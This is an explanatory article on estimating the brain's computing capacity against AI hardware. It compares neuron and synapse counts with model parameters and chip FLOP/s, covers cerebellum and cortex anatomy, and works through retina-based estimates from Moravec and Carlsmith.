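# Neurons or synapses: how the brain's computing capacity is compared with AI hardware

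## Neurons, synapses and the units used to measure AI hardware

The human brain is the only working example researchers have for studying how much computing power human-level ability requires. They estimate how much computing the brain does, using the same units engineers use for computer chips, and compare the estimate with the chips' performance. Forecasters use the comparison to judge when machines could match people, and neuroscientists who hope to run a copy of a brain on a computer use it to plan their hardware. Much of the disagreement over the estimates comes from the choice of what to count in the brain.

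The two obvious units for measuring a brain are neurons, the cells that collect signals and send out electrical pulses, and synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. Engineers measure the size of a large language model (a program that has learned to predict text) in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released Large 4, a model with one trillion parameters, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). One trillion is about twelve times the number of neurons in a brain, and between a hundredth and a thousandth of the number of synapses. Whether Large 4 looks bigger than a brain therefore depends on the unit, and choosing one requires knowing what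 neurons, synapses and parameters do.

### From spike to firing decision

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives the standard account of how a neuron works. A neuron has a cell body, a set of branching input fibres called dendrites, and one long output fibre called the axon. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain different concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps briefly in what is called a spike.

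The spike travels along the axon to the tips of its branches, where it lets calcium into the cell. The calcium can cause small sacs to release molecules called neurotransmitters, which drift across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next cell, usually on one of its dendrites. The receptors open channels that slightly raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage. Release is partly random, and the share of spikes that release any neurotransmitter ranges from less than one in ten at some release sites to more than nine in ten at others.

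Neuroscientists summarise the expected size and direction of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron in a single number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the past activity of the two neurons, and these changes are a large part of learning. Carlsmith calls each arrival of a spike at a synapse a "spike through synapse". One spike causes thousands of these events, because the neuron's axon forms thousands of synapses.

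The receiving neuron adds up the recent pushes, and if the total carries its voltage over the threshold, it fires. The step from summed input to spike or no spike is the firing decision. According to the Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain*, an average neuron has about 7,000 synapses, which gives roughly 600 trillion for the whole brain. (Neurons also signal by other routes, including direct electrical junctions and chemicals that spread widely through the tissue. The simplest estimates leave these out.)

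### The artificial unit and its parameters

An artificial neural network keeps a thin version of this arrangement. Its basic element is a unit, which many textbooks call a "neuron", and that habit has done a good deal to confuse the comparison. In lecture notes from UBC, the University of British Columbia, the formula for a unit is

y = α(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

An artificial neuron multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the products and a constant b (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function α. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The Royal Society of Biology points out that an artificial neuron's output depends only on its present inputs, whereas a biological neuron's voltage and firing rate also depend on inputs it received recently.

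A small example shows where most of a layer's computation occurs. Suppose a layer has two units and three inputs, with values 2, 1 and 3. The first unit has weights 0.5, −1 and 1 and a bias of −1, so its sum is −1 + 1 − 1 + 3 = 2. The second has weights −1, 2 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.5, so its sum is 0.5 − 2 + 2 − 1.5 = −1. A common nonlinearity, the rectified linear unit, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so the layer's outputs are 2 and 0.

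This layer has two units and six weights, one for each pairing of an input with a unit. The two biases bring the total to eight parameters. To compute a unit's sum, a computer starts with the bias, then multiplies each input by its weight and adds the result to the running sum. Engineers call each of these steps a multiply-accumulate and count it as two operations. The layer's six connections therefore take twelve operations, and the computer also applies the nonlinearity once for each of the two units.

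If the layer grows tenfold on both sides, to thirty inputs and twenty units, it has ten times as many units but a hundred times as many weights (600) and operations (1,200). In general, a layer with n inputs and m outputs has m units and n × m weights, and it performs about 2 × n × m operations each time it runs.

| In the brain | In an artificial network | Number in a layer with n inputs and m outputs |
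|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Unit | m |
| Synapse, with its synaptic weight | Weight | n × m |
| Spike through synapse | Multiply-accumulate | n × m for each run |
| Firing decision | Nonlinearity | m for each run |

Real layers are much wider. In Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 7,168 values feed into groups of 2,048 units (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025). A layer of that shape has 14.7 million weights and needs about 29 million operations to compute the inputs to 2,048 nonlinearities. Each unit has, by coincidence, about as many inputs as the average neuron has synapses.

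### What the hardware figures measure

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, as significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a pair of these numbers, and a chip's speed in FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs it can do per second. Chip makers calculate this speed by counting multiply-accumulates, each of which is a multiplication and an addition, or two FLOPs. Course notes from the University of Washington give the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip with 432 specialised cores. In each clock tick, a core can multiply two small blocks of numbers, which takes 256 multiply-accumulates, or 512 FLOPs. The clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, so the chip's speed is 432 × 512 × 1.41 billion, or about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Each connection in a neural network takes one multiply-accumulate to process, so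 an AI chip's headline speed is in effect twice the number of connections it can process per second.

Its successor, the H100, has a peak of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers but reaches only 80 to 85% of that in normal use, according to *All About Rooflines* (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, 2025). Precision, the number of bits used for each number, matters because less precise numbers are faster to process and take less memory. A Google chip that Austin and colleagues use as an example does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) calls the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 4 bits for each weight, according to its model card. Its weights therefore fit in about 1.4 terabytes, where 16-bit weights would need 5.6. The estimates that Carlsmith collects for the information in a synapse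 range from a quarter of a bit to about 5 bits, though the study behind one of the higher figures, 4.7 bits, gives it as a minimum. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

Speed is useful only if the chip can hold the weights and fetch them quickly enough. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast main memory, so storing a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes thirteen of these chips. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between that memory and the arithmetic circuits, is 3.35 terabytes a second. In the time it takes to fetch one byte, the chip could do almost 300 FLOPs. But a 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, and one pass through the network uses it for a single multiply-accumulate (two FLOPs), or one FLOP per byte. To keep its arithmetic circuits busy, the chip must therefore process about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) together, reusing each weight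 for all of them. With much smaller batches, most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle.

Memory also limits brain simulations. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a network the size of the human brain, lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights and had to regenerate the connections at every time step. Carlsmith's own estimates assume that memory and bandwidth are plentiful, so he warns that they don't show which actual computers could match a brain.

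### Which unit fits

A unit is useful for comparing brains with chips if its count tells you how many operations the system performs and how much information it stores, and if the resources needed to run the system on a chip scale with that count. Connections meet these criteria well. In the simplest model, a spike arriving at a synapse adds the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage. Because a spike is all or nothing, this requires no multiplication and takes one FLOP. The weights also store the system's information. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, multiplies the synapse count by 4.7 bits and gets 59 to 590 terabytes for the human brain, while the most memory on any of the 170 AI accelerators in the same review is 288 gigabytes. On a chip, both arithmetic and memory traffic grow with the number of weights.

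A neuron count is of little use for comparing the brain with AI hardware without the number of synapses per neuron. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), a researcher's blog post, notes in passing that neurons may not be what matters, because the brain's effective parameters come mainly from its synapses. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) mentions two simple rules, which count one FLOP each time a neuron could fire or one FLOP each time a connection could. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, the second rule gives an estimate 1,000 to 10,000 times higher than the first.

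Neurons could still be the better unit if deciding whether to spike took many thousands of operations, because that could match or exceed the computation done by a neuron's synapses. Some researchers suspect that dendrites do enough processing to make this true, and this possibility is the most serious objection to using synapses as the unit.

Comparing parameters with neurons is popular but misleading, because a parameter is a number attached to one connection, while a neuron has thousands of connections. By that measure GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, already had about twice the capacity of a brain. *A Neural Network* (2023) instead compares GPT-3's roughly 10 million units with the brain's 100 billion neurons, and its 175 billion parameters with perhaps 100 trillion synapses. By these measures, GPT-3 has 10,000 times fewer units than the brain has neurons,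 and nearly 600 times fewer parameters than it has synapses. Kimi K2's published dimensions are 60 layers with 385 groups of 2,048 units in each, which gives about 47 million units, some 1,800 times fewer than the brain's neurons. Its 1.04 trillion parameters should be compared with synapses, and *Hostages* (2026) notes that people often make this comparison, though whether one parameter does the work of one synapse is a separate question.

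Comparing synapses with parameters still needs some care, because a model may not use all its parameters at once. Kimi K2 uses only 32.6 billion of its parameters for any one token. In each layer, it picks 8 of the 384 specialised groups and adds one that is always on. The full parameter count reflects how much the model stores, and the active count reflects how much it computes per token. Similarly, a synapse holds its weight all the time but acts only when a spike arrives.

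Transistors, the tiny switches that make up chips, are a poor match for neurons too. A transistor is either on or off and has no adjustable strength. Many transistors together carry out the long series of simpler logical steps in one FLOP, and many others do no arithmetic. Fast on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit, so the 50 megabytes of second-level cache on an H100 take about 2.4 billion transistors for storage alone.

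### Enough to match, enough to copy, enough to train

Even with the unit settled, "how much computing power is the brain worth?" can mean several things, and writers slide between them.

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform, given the right software. He compares this to planning a bridge when you know of only one other bridge. You can count its bricks to learn how many are enough, but a cleverer design might need far fewer. His range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is likewise an estimate of what would probably be enough, and he declines to call any single number the brain's "equivalent".

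Copying a brain is a different task from matching its abilities. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces a brain's internal cause and effect at some chosen level of detail, and call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style very well but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out. The computing power an emulation needs depends on its level of detail. Carlsmith quotes estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules. A high estimate for copying a brain is therefore not evidence that matching its abilities is out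 of reach.

FLOP/s measures a rate, whereas the computation used in training is a total, measured in FLOPs. In Carlsmith's example, an image classifier needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. The gap is also large for a current model such as Kimi K2, which uses about 65 billion FLOPs per token, two for each of its 32.6 billion active parameters. Producing text at the pace of human speech, around 200 words or 400 tokens a minute, would take roughly a two-thousandth of the peak speed of one H100, though the model's size means it would need the memory of many. Running its 15.5 trillion training tokens through the finished network once, without the extra computation that learning requires, would take one H100 32 years at full speed. By comparison, a person hears and reads perhaps 100 million to a billion words by adulthood.

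## The cerebellum: most of the brain's neurons, few of its synapses

The cerebellum is a tightly folded structure at the back of the head, below the much larger cerebral cortex. It coordinates movement and plays some part in thought and language. According to *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009), it has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but weighs 154 grams, about a tenth of the brain's weight. The cortex, including the nerve fibers beneath it, weighs 1,233 grams and has 16 billion neurons.

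Whether the cerebellum or the cortex has more computing capacity depends on whether neurons or synapses are counted. The cerebellum has more than four times as many neurons as the cortex, but the cortex has 20 to 30 times as many synapses, roughly 160 trillion against 6 to 9 trillion. In *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) reasoned that simulating a human-sized cerebellum would accomplish 80% of a whole-brain simulation, because the cerebellum has 80% of the brain's neurons. The model they ran on a Japanese supercomputer had 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, about 3% of the brain's synapses.

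### Counting neurons

For decades, textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion, usually without a reference. When Herculano-Houzel and a colleague informally surveyed senior neuroscientists in 2007, most thought the number was well established, but none could cite an original source for it.

Azevedo and colleagues (2009) counted the brain's cells directly in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*. Counting cells in slices of brain is difficult mainly because neurons are packed more densely in some places than in others. The researchers' method, the isotropic fractionator, avoids this problem. They divide the brain into regions and break down the cells of each region until the nuclei float free in a liquid, which they stir to spread the nuclei evenly. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting nuclei is the same as counting cells. An antibody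 then marks the nuclei that contain NeuN, a protein found in neurons but not in the brain's other cells. If a drop holds one ten-millionth of the liquid and contains 10,000 nuclei, of which 8,000 are marked, the region has about 80 billion neurons.

Azevedo and colleagues estimated that the adult male brain has 86.1 billion neurons, give or take 8.1 billion, and about as many other cells. Some estimates from sampled slices are higher. Herculano-Houzel cites figures of 21 to 26 billion for the cortex and 101 billion for the cerebellum, which would bring the whole brain to more than 120 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, compares three studies of the cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals within each study differed by 100% or more. The cortical neuron count is therefore uncertain by a factor of about two. The cerebellum still has more neurons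 than the cortex, since even the highest individual count in those studies, 32 billion, is less than half of the cerebellum's 69 billion.

### Counting synapses

Synapses are far smaller and more numerous than cells, so anatomists count them in tiny samples under an electron microscope and scale up. In *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex*, Tang and colleagues (2001) did this for the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up nearly all of the human cerebral cortex, in the brains of five young men. They divided one hemisphere of each brain into four regions and estimated the volume of neocortex in each by laying a grid of points over slices and counting the points that landed on it. To measure synapse density, they compared neighbouring ultra-thin sections and counted only synapses that appeared in one but not the next, because large synapses extend through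 more sections and would otherwise inflate the total. Multiplying density by volume gave an average of 164 trillion synapses, and the five brains varied around that average by about 17%.

The brains came from autopsies, so synapses may have decayed before anyone preserved the tissue. Tang and colleagues tested this by leaving the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs in similar conditions for two days. The density of synapses fell by 3.9%, too little to distinguish from chance. Pakkenberg, Pelvig, Marner and colleagues (2003), in *Aging and the human neocortex*, give a similar total of about 150 trillion synapses.

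Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, examined a much larger sample, a cubic millimetre of cortex that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. They cut it into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick, photographed every slice, and trained software to trace the cells and find the synapses. The software found 149.9 million synapses. The team then checked a selection of axons by hand and found that the software had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses, which push a neuron towards firing, and 35% of the inhibitory ones, which hold it back. About 3% of its detections were mistakes. After correcting for these errors and for synapses assigned to the wrong type, the team estimated about 153 million.

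The errors in that count are small for this kind of work, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. The patient's epilepsy or her medication may have altered the fine structure, although the tissue looked normal under a light microscope. An earlier version of the study, *A connectomic study of a petascale fragment of human cerebral cortex*, reported 130 million synapses for the same tissue, so reanalysis alone raised the count by 15%. Other researchers use much higher densities. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, more than four times what Shapson-Coe and colleagues found, though the Shapson-Coe sample includes some white matter, which has few synapses.

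Some of the larger totals are poorly supported. *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, lists a published figure of 360 trillion, which comes from multiplying the number of cortical neurons by 29,800 synapses each. According to a note in the entry, the source cited for the 29,800 does not contain that number. The evidence best supports a total of around 150 trillion for the cortex, though the true number could be a good deal higher.

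### Tiny cells and enormous ones

Nearly all the neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which are among the smallest in the brain. According to *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria*, a granule cell has four or five dendrites and receives only four or five excitatory synapses. Together, the 69 billion granule cells receive about 0.3 trillion of these synapses.

Humans have only about 15 million Purkinje cells, one for every 4,600 granule cells, and Purkinje axons are the only route out of the cerebellar cortex. Granule cell axons run through a Purkinje cell's dendrites and form synapses on small bumps called spines. Busch and Hansel (2025), in *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, traced five human Purkinje cells and found that each had about 64,000 micrometres (6.4 centimetres) of dendrite, with 6.8 spines per micrometre. That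 works out to about 430,000 spines per cell, and Busch and Hansel put the range at 400,000 to 600,000.

Busch and Hansel also think a human Purkinje cell might receive as many as a million inputs. Some human spines have one large head with several swellings, and each swelling might hold its own synapse, though their microscope couldn't resolve this. Masoli, Rizza and colleagues (2025), in *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells*, prefer an average of about 360,000. They cite Busch and Hansel as disproving the million, although Busch and Hansel still consider it possible. Masoli and colleagues also list another set of human reconstructions with about 20,000 micrometres of dendrite and two spines per micrometre, which would come to only 40,000 spines per cell. They suspect such lengths are too short because thin branches were not fully traced.

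The cerebellum's 15 million Purkinje cells have 5.4 trillion synapses in total if each has 360,000, and 9 trillion if each has 600,000. Adding the granule cells' inputs gives about 6 to 9 trillion for the cerebellum. This leaves out synapses on the cerebellum's other inhibitory neurons, so the true total is somewhat higher. Even at a million synapses per Purkinje cell, the total would be about 15 trillion, less than a tenth of Tang's figure for the cortex.

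| | Cerebral cortex | Cerebellum |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1,233 g | 154 g |
| Neurons | 16 billion | 69 billion |
| Synapses | 150 to 164 trillion | 6 to 9 trillion |
| Synapses per neuron | about 10,000 | about 100 |

The anatomical estimate is close to the 5.4 trillion synapses in the model by Yamaura and colleagues, but the agreement is partly luck, because the model has too many Purkinje cells with too few inputs each and the discrepancies roughly cancel. Its synapse total follows from the connection probabilities they chose for each pair of cell types, not from a measurement. They also gave the model 1,024 Purkinje cells per square millimetre, although the studies they cite found between 330 and 650. The whole model therefore has about 85 million Purkinje cells, more than five times the human number. Even if every synapse in the model were on a Purkinje cell, each cell would have only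 about 63,000, far fewer than Busch and Hansel found.

As an artificial network, the cerebellum would have a layer of 69 billion units with four or five weights each, feeding a layer of 15 million Purkinje cells with several hundred thousand weights each. The Purkinje cells would be about 0.02% of the units but have around 95% of the weights.

Even so, the number of neurons affects the estimate more in the cerebellum than in the cortex. Suppose that processing a signal at a synapse takes one operation, deciding whether a neuron fires takes 100, and both happen equally often. In the cortex, the firing decision would add 1% to the work of a neuron's 10,000 synapses. In the cerebellum, it would roughly double the work, because there are only about 100 synapses per neuron. If firing decisions take many operations, the cerebellum's share of the brain's computation is therefore larger than its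 share of the synapses.

### Two easy mistakes

Because the two regions are so different, it's risky to apply an average from one to the other. The Royal Society of Biology gives a figure of 7,000 synapses for an average neuron, or about 600 trillion for the whole brain. *Scale of the Human Brain*, a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, traces the same 7,000 figure from Wikipedia to an article in the journal *Neurology*. That article applies it only to the neocortex's roughly 20 billion neurons, which gives 140 trillion synapses. BioNumbers' *Average number of synaptic connections each neocortical neuron has* gives the same origin and names Pakkenberg and colleagues as the primary source. Multiplying 7,000 by all 86 billion neurons in the brain assumes that each granule cell has 7,000 synapses, when it has four or five inputs.

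AI Impacts instead estimates the whole brain at 180 to 320 trillion synapses, by scaling up from the neocortex according to its share of the brain's volume and energy use. Counting the cerebellum directly suggests a figure near the bottom of that range. The cortex has about 164 trillion synapses, the cerebellum has 6 to 9 trillion, and the rest of the brain weighs about 120 grams. If the rest had as many synapses per gram as the cortex, it would add about 16 trillion. The total would be around 190 trillion, or about 2,200 per neuron, less than a third of the popular figure.

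Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* reported that the 2024 sample contained roughly 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, or about 2,600 synapses per cell. It would be a mistake to read this as the number per neuron, because most of those cells aren't neurons. Jain (2024), in *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, breaks them down into about 16,000 neurons, 32,000 glia (cells that support and insulate neurons) and 8,000 blood vessel cells. Dividing the synapses by the neurons alone gives about 9,300 per neuron.

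The two results can be checked against the totals from electron-microscope sampling. At 9,300 synapses per neuron, the cortex's 16 billion neurons would have 149 trillion synapses, almost exactly the total that Pakkenberg and colleagues report. At 2,600 per neuron, they would have 42 trillion, about a quarter of what Tang and colleagues found. The close match should be treated with caution, though, because neurons in the sample behind the 9,300 figure were about a third sparser than earlier studies of the same part of the brain had suggested. At the earlier density, the same number of synapses would be only about 6,200 per neuron.

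### Missing cerebellums, elephants and monkeys

Neuron counts and synapse counts rank the two regions differently, but this doesn't show which is the better guide to ability. Studying brains in which one of the counts is unusual can help answer that.

A very small number of people are born without a cerebellum. In 2014 doctors in China described one, a 24-year-old woman. She had started speaking intelligibly at six and walking on her own at seven, and as an adult she had an unsteady gait, slurred speech and a mild intellectual impairment. She was missing about 80% of the usual number of neurons but only 3 to 5% of the synapses. If neuron count measured computing capacity, she would have lost four fifths of hers and should have been much more impaired.

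The cerebellum probably contributes more than her case suggests, because a brain that develops without one has years to adapt. People who damage a mature cerebellum often lose the ability to judge how far to move, so a hand reaching for a cup overshoots or stops short. Masoli and colleagues also list language, emotion and higher cognition among the functions that involve the cerebellum. But the effects of damage are an imperfect measure of computing capacity. Damage to the brainstem can be fatal because the brainstem controls breathing, even though it has fewer than a billion neurons.

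In 2009 Herculano-Houzel predicted that an African elephant has 23 billion neurons if elephant brains grow by the same rules as rodent brains, or 241 billion if they follow the rules for primates. She thought the rodent rules more likely. When anatomists later counted the neurons in an elephant's brain, they found about 257 billion, three times the human number. If total neurons measured cognitive capacity, an elephant would have three times as much as a person. But about 251 billion of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, and fewer than 6 billion were in the cortex. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a range of 6 to 11 billion cortical neurons for whales and elephants, and 12 to 16 billion for humans.

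Defenders of neuron counts can reasonably reply that only cortical neurons should be counted. Herculano-Houzel points out that a capuchin monkey has a smaller brain than a capybara, a giant rodent (52 grams against 75), but a far richer repertoire of behaviour. The monkey has 1.1 billion cortical neurons and the capybara 0.3 billion. The owl monkey and the agouti, another rodent, have brains of about the same size, and the monkey again has about four times as many cortical neurons. She attributes this to how brain size scales with the number of neurons. Ten times as many neurons make a rodent's brain 35 times larger, because the neurons also get bigger, but a primate's brain only 11 times larger. Humans have the largest primate brain and so, on her account, probably the most cortical neurons of any animal.

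This is strong evidence that cortical neuron counts track ability, but weaker evidence that the neuron is the right unit. Among primates, the average neuron, including its branches and synapses, stays about the same size as brains get larger. Neurons and synapses should then increase together, so ranking primates by either would give much the same order. Herculano-Houzel herself expects abilities to rise faster than the number of neurons, because neurons combine through their synapses. The reply also depends on leaving out the cerebellum, which has four fifths of human neurons. The reason to leave it out is that it has few of the brain's synapses, which a count of neurons alone doesn't reveal.

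Ranking animals by synapses also has problems. If elephant neurons are larger than human ones, as Herculano-Houzel's rodent rules would imply, each could have more synapses, and an elephant's cortex might have at least as many as a person's. Anatomists found that cortical neurons in primates receive two to five times fewer synapses than those in mice, even though primates are more capable. But tissue densities suggest that human neurons have more synapses than mouse neurons. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* reports about a billion synapses in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, and Shapson-Coe and colleagues report that this volume has nearly ten times as many neurons as their human sample. That works out at a little over 6,000 synapses per mouse neuron, against 9,300 per human neuron. The findings may conflict because monkeys aren't a good guide to humans, or because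 the studies looked at different kinds of cell. Either way, a primate's cortex has so many more neurons than a mouse's that it has far more synapses in total.

Ranking brains by synapses can mislead because a synapse count is a poor measure of how well a network has been trained. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* reports that the density of synapses in this part of the brain peaks at age one or two, about 50% above the adult average, then declines until about sixteen. Yet adults outperform toddlers at almost every cognitive task, presumably because learning has made better use of the connections that remain.

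## The retina: scaling one small circuit up to a whole brain

Counting the neurons or synapses in a brain region measures its size, but not how much computing it does. Carlsmith describes what he calls the functional method, which estimates the computing without knowing how the neurons work. You choose a part of the nervous system whose job a machine can already do, find how many operations per second the machine uses, and multiply by the size of the whole brain relative to that part. The estimate depends on whether you measure size in neurons or synapses, because the brain may have a thousand times as many neurons as the part but a hundred thousand times as many synapses.

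The best-known example uses the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it better than almost any other part of the nervous system, partly because its inputs and outputs are clear, it keeps most of its function in a dish, and an experimenter can control everything it receives by shining patterns of light on it (Meister, 2025, *The Standard Model of the Retina*).

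### Moravec's estimate

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the retina with robot vision programs. The human retina has about 100 million neurons, most of them light-sensitive cells. Their signals pass through intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treats each ganglion cell as detecting either a difference in brightness across one small patch of the image (an edge) or a change in that patch over time (motion). By his count, the retina makes about a million detections per image and processes ten images a second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames.

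A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take 1 million × 100 × 10, or 10⁹ calculations per second. Moravec estimated that the brain, at about 1,500 cubic centimetres, has 100,000 times the retina's volume. Scaling up by that factor gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain, about a tenth of the peak speed of one H100.

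Moravec's estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the 100 billion neurons he assumed a brain has. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes in a second. His estimate is for efficient programs that do the job of about a thousand neurons together, without representing them individually.

### What to multiply by

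In the 1980s, Moravec multiplied the same 10⁹ by the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina and got 10¹³ for the brain, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The switch raised his estimate for the brain tenfold, though his figure for the retina stayed the same.

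Carlsmith gives the ratio between brain and retina for five units, and the total that each implies:

| Unit | Brain divided by retina | Calculations per second for the brain, starting from 10⁹ for the retina |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
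| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² |

Depending on the unit, a brain needs anywhere from a thousandth of an H100 to a whole one.

Much of the uncertainty within each row comes from the figures for the retina. Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, or under 0.05 cubic centimetres. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose figures Carlsmith uses for the lower ratios, gives it an area of 25 square centimetres and a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. The neuron ratio depends on whether the light-sensitive cells are counted as neurons. The retina has about 100 million neurons with them and about 10 million without.

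The synapse ratio relies on Sarpeshkar's figure of one billion synapses in the retina, but Carlsmith couldn't find the source of that figure. *Parameter vs Synapse?*, an online forum post, puts the number nearer 10 billion. Dividing the brain's roughly 190 trillion synapses by one billion gives a ratio of 190,000 and a total of 1.9 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, while dividing by 10 billion gives a tenth of each.

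Scaling by neurons assumes that an average neuron in the brain takes as much computation to imitate as one in the retina. By Sarpeshkar's count, a retinal neuron has only about ten synapses, compared with about 2,200 for the average brain neuron and 10,000 in the cortex. If a neuron's computation grows with its number of inputs, scaling by neurons gives a total that is far too low. Moravec made a related argument for scaling by volume, writing that retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, and that evolution can shrink neurons while keeping the total energy and materials they use the same. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues are too different in structure to compare by volume, and preferred to scale by neuron count. Synapses seem the most sensible unit to scale by, but the retina's synapse count is the least reliable number in the comparison.

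### Networks that predict the retina's output

Moravec's 10⁹ is open to doubt because he compared the retina with hand-written code. *Parameter vs Synapse?* argues that, on tasks programmers understand, such code plausibly needs much less computing than a learned program. If so, his estimate is a poor guide to AI that learns its skills. A better test would measure how much computing a learned model needs to do the retina's job.

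The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for. Meister counts about 40 types of ganglion cell. Some fire when an object moves differently from its background, and others respond more strongly to approaching surfaces than to receding ones.

Neuroscientists have trained neural networks to predict ganglion cells' activity from what the eye sees, and Carlsmith bases his estimates on two of these networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one in 2019 on recordings from salamander retinas. Its input is the last 400 milliseconds of a black-and-white scene, as 40 images of 50 × 50 pixels, and its three layers predict how fast each cell fires. A ganglion cell's response varies even when the same scene is repeated, so the fairest standard for the predictions is how well the cell's own responses agree. The network's predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the cells' responses, compared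 with about 0.8 between a cell's responses to repeated showings.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020), Stephen Baccus, a Stanford neurobiologist who worked on the network, went through the computation it requires. Each unit in the first layer covers a patch of 15 × 15 pixels across all 40 images, which takes 9,000 multiply-accumulates, or 18,000 FLOPs. With 10,368 of these units, the first layer needs 187 million FLOPs. The second layer adds about 10 million, and the last adds 11,000 for each ganglion cell. The network repeats this every 10 milliseconds, so predicting one cell takes about 20 billion FLOP/s.

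Additional cells can share the first two layers, so the computation per cell falls quickly as cells are added. For 2,500 cells, the network needs 22.4 billion FLOP/s, or about 10⁷ per cell. That is 10,000 times Moravec's 1,000 calculations per cell, and it implies 10¹³ FLOP/s for a human retina.

Carlsmith says he doesn't know how many cells should share a network, but 2,500 seems reasonable. Dobek, Jankowski and Krawiec (2025) reused the salamander recordings in *Modeling Retinal Ganglion Cells with Neural Differential Equations* and report that each pixel covered 50 micrometres of retina, so the whole input covered 6.25 square millimetres. If a million human ganglion cells are spread over Sarpeshkar's 25 square centimetres, 6.25 square millimetres contains 2,500 of them on average.

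Batty et al. (2017), in *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, instead used a recurrent network, whose units also receive the network's own earlier outputs. It has two layers of 50 units, takes a patch of 31 × 31 pixels as input, and accounts for about 80% of the variation in the cells' responses that isn't noise. Each step takes about 100,000 FLOPs and covers 0.83 milliseconds, so the network needs about 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith wasn't sure how the computation would scale, so he assumes that each ganglion cell needs its own copy and gets 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina.

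Multiplying the two results by the neuron ratio gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain, and multiplying them by the synapse ratio gives 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. Even the lowest of these is a hundred times Moravec's 1998 estimate. The increase is partly because predicting when individual cells fire is harder than finding edges.

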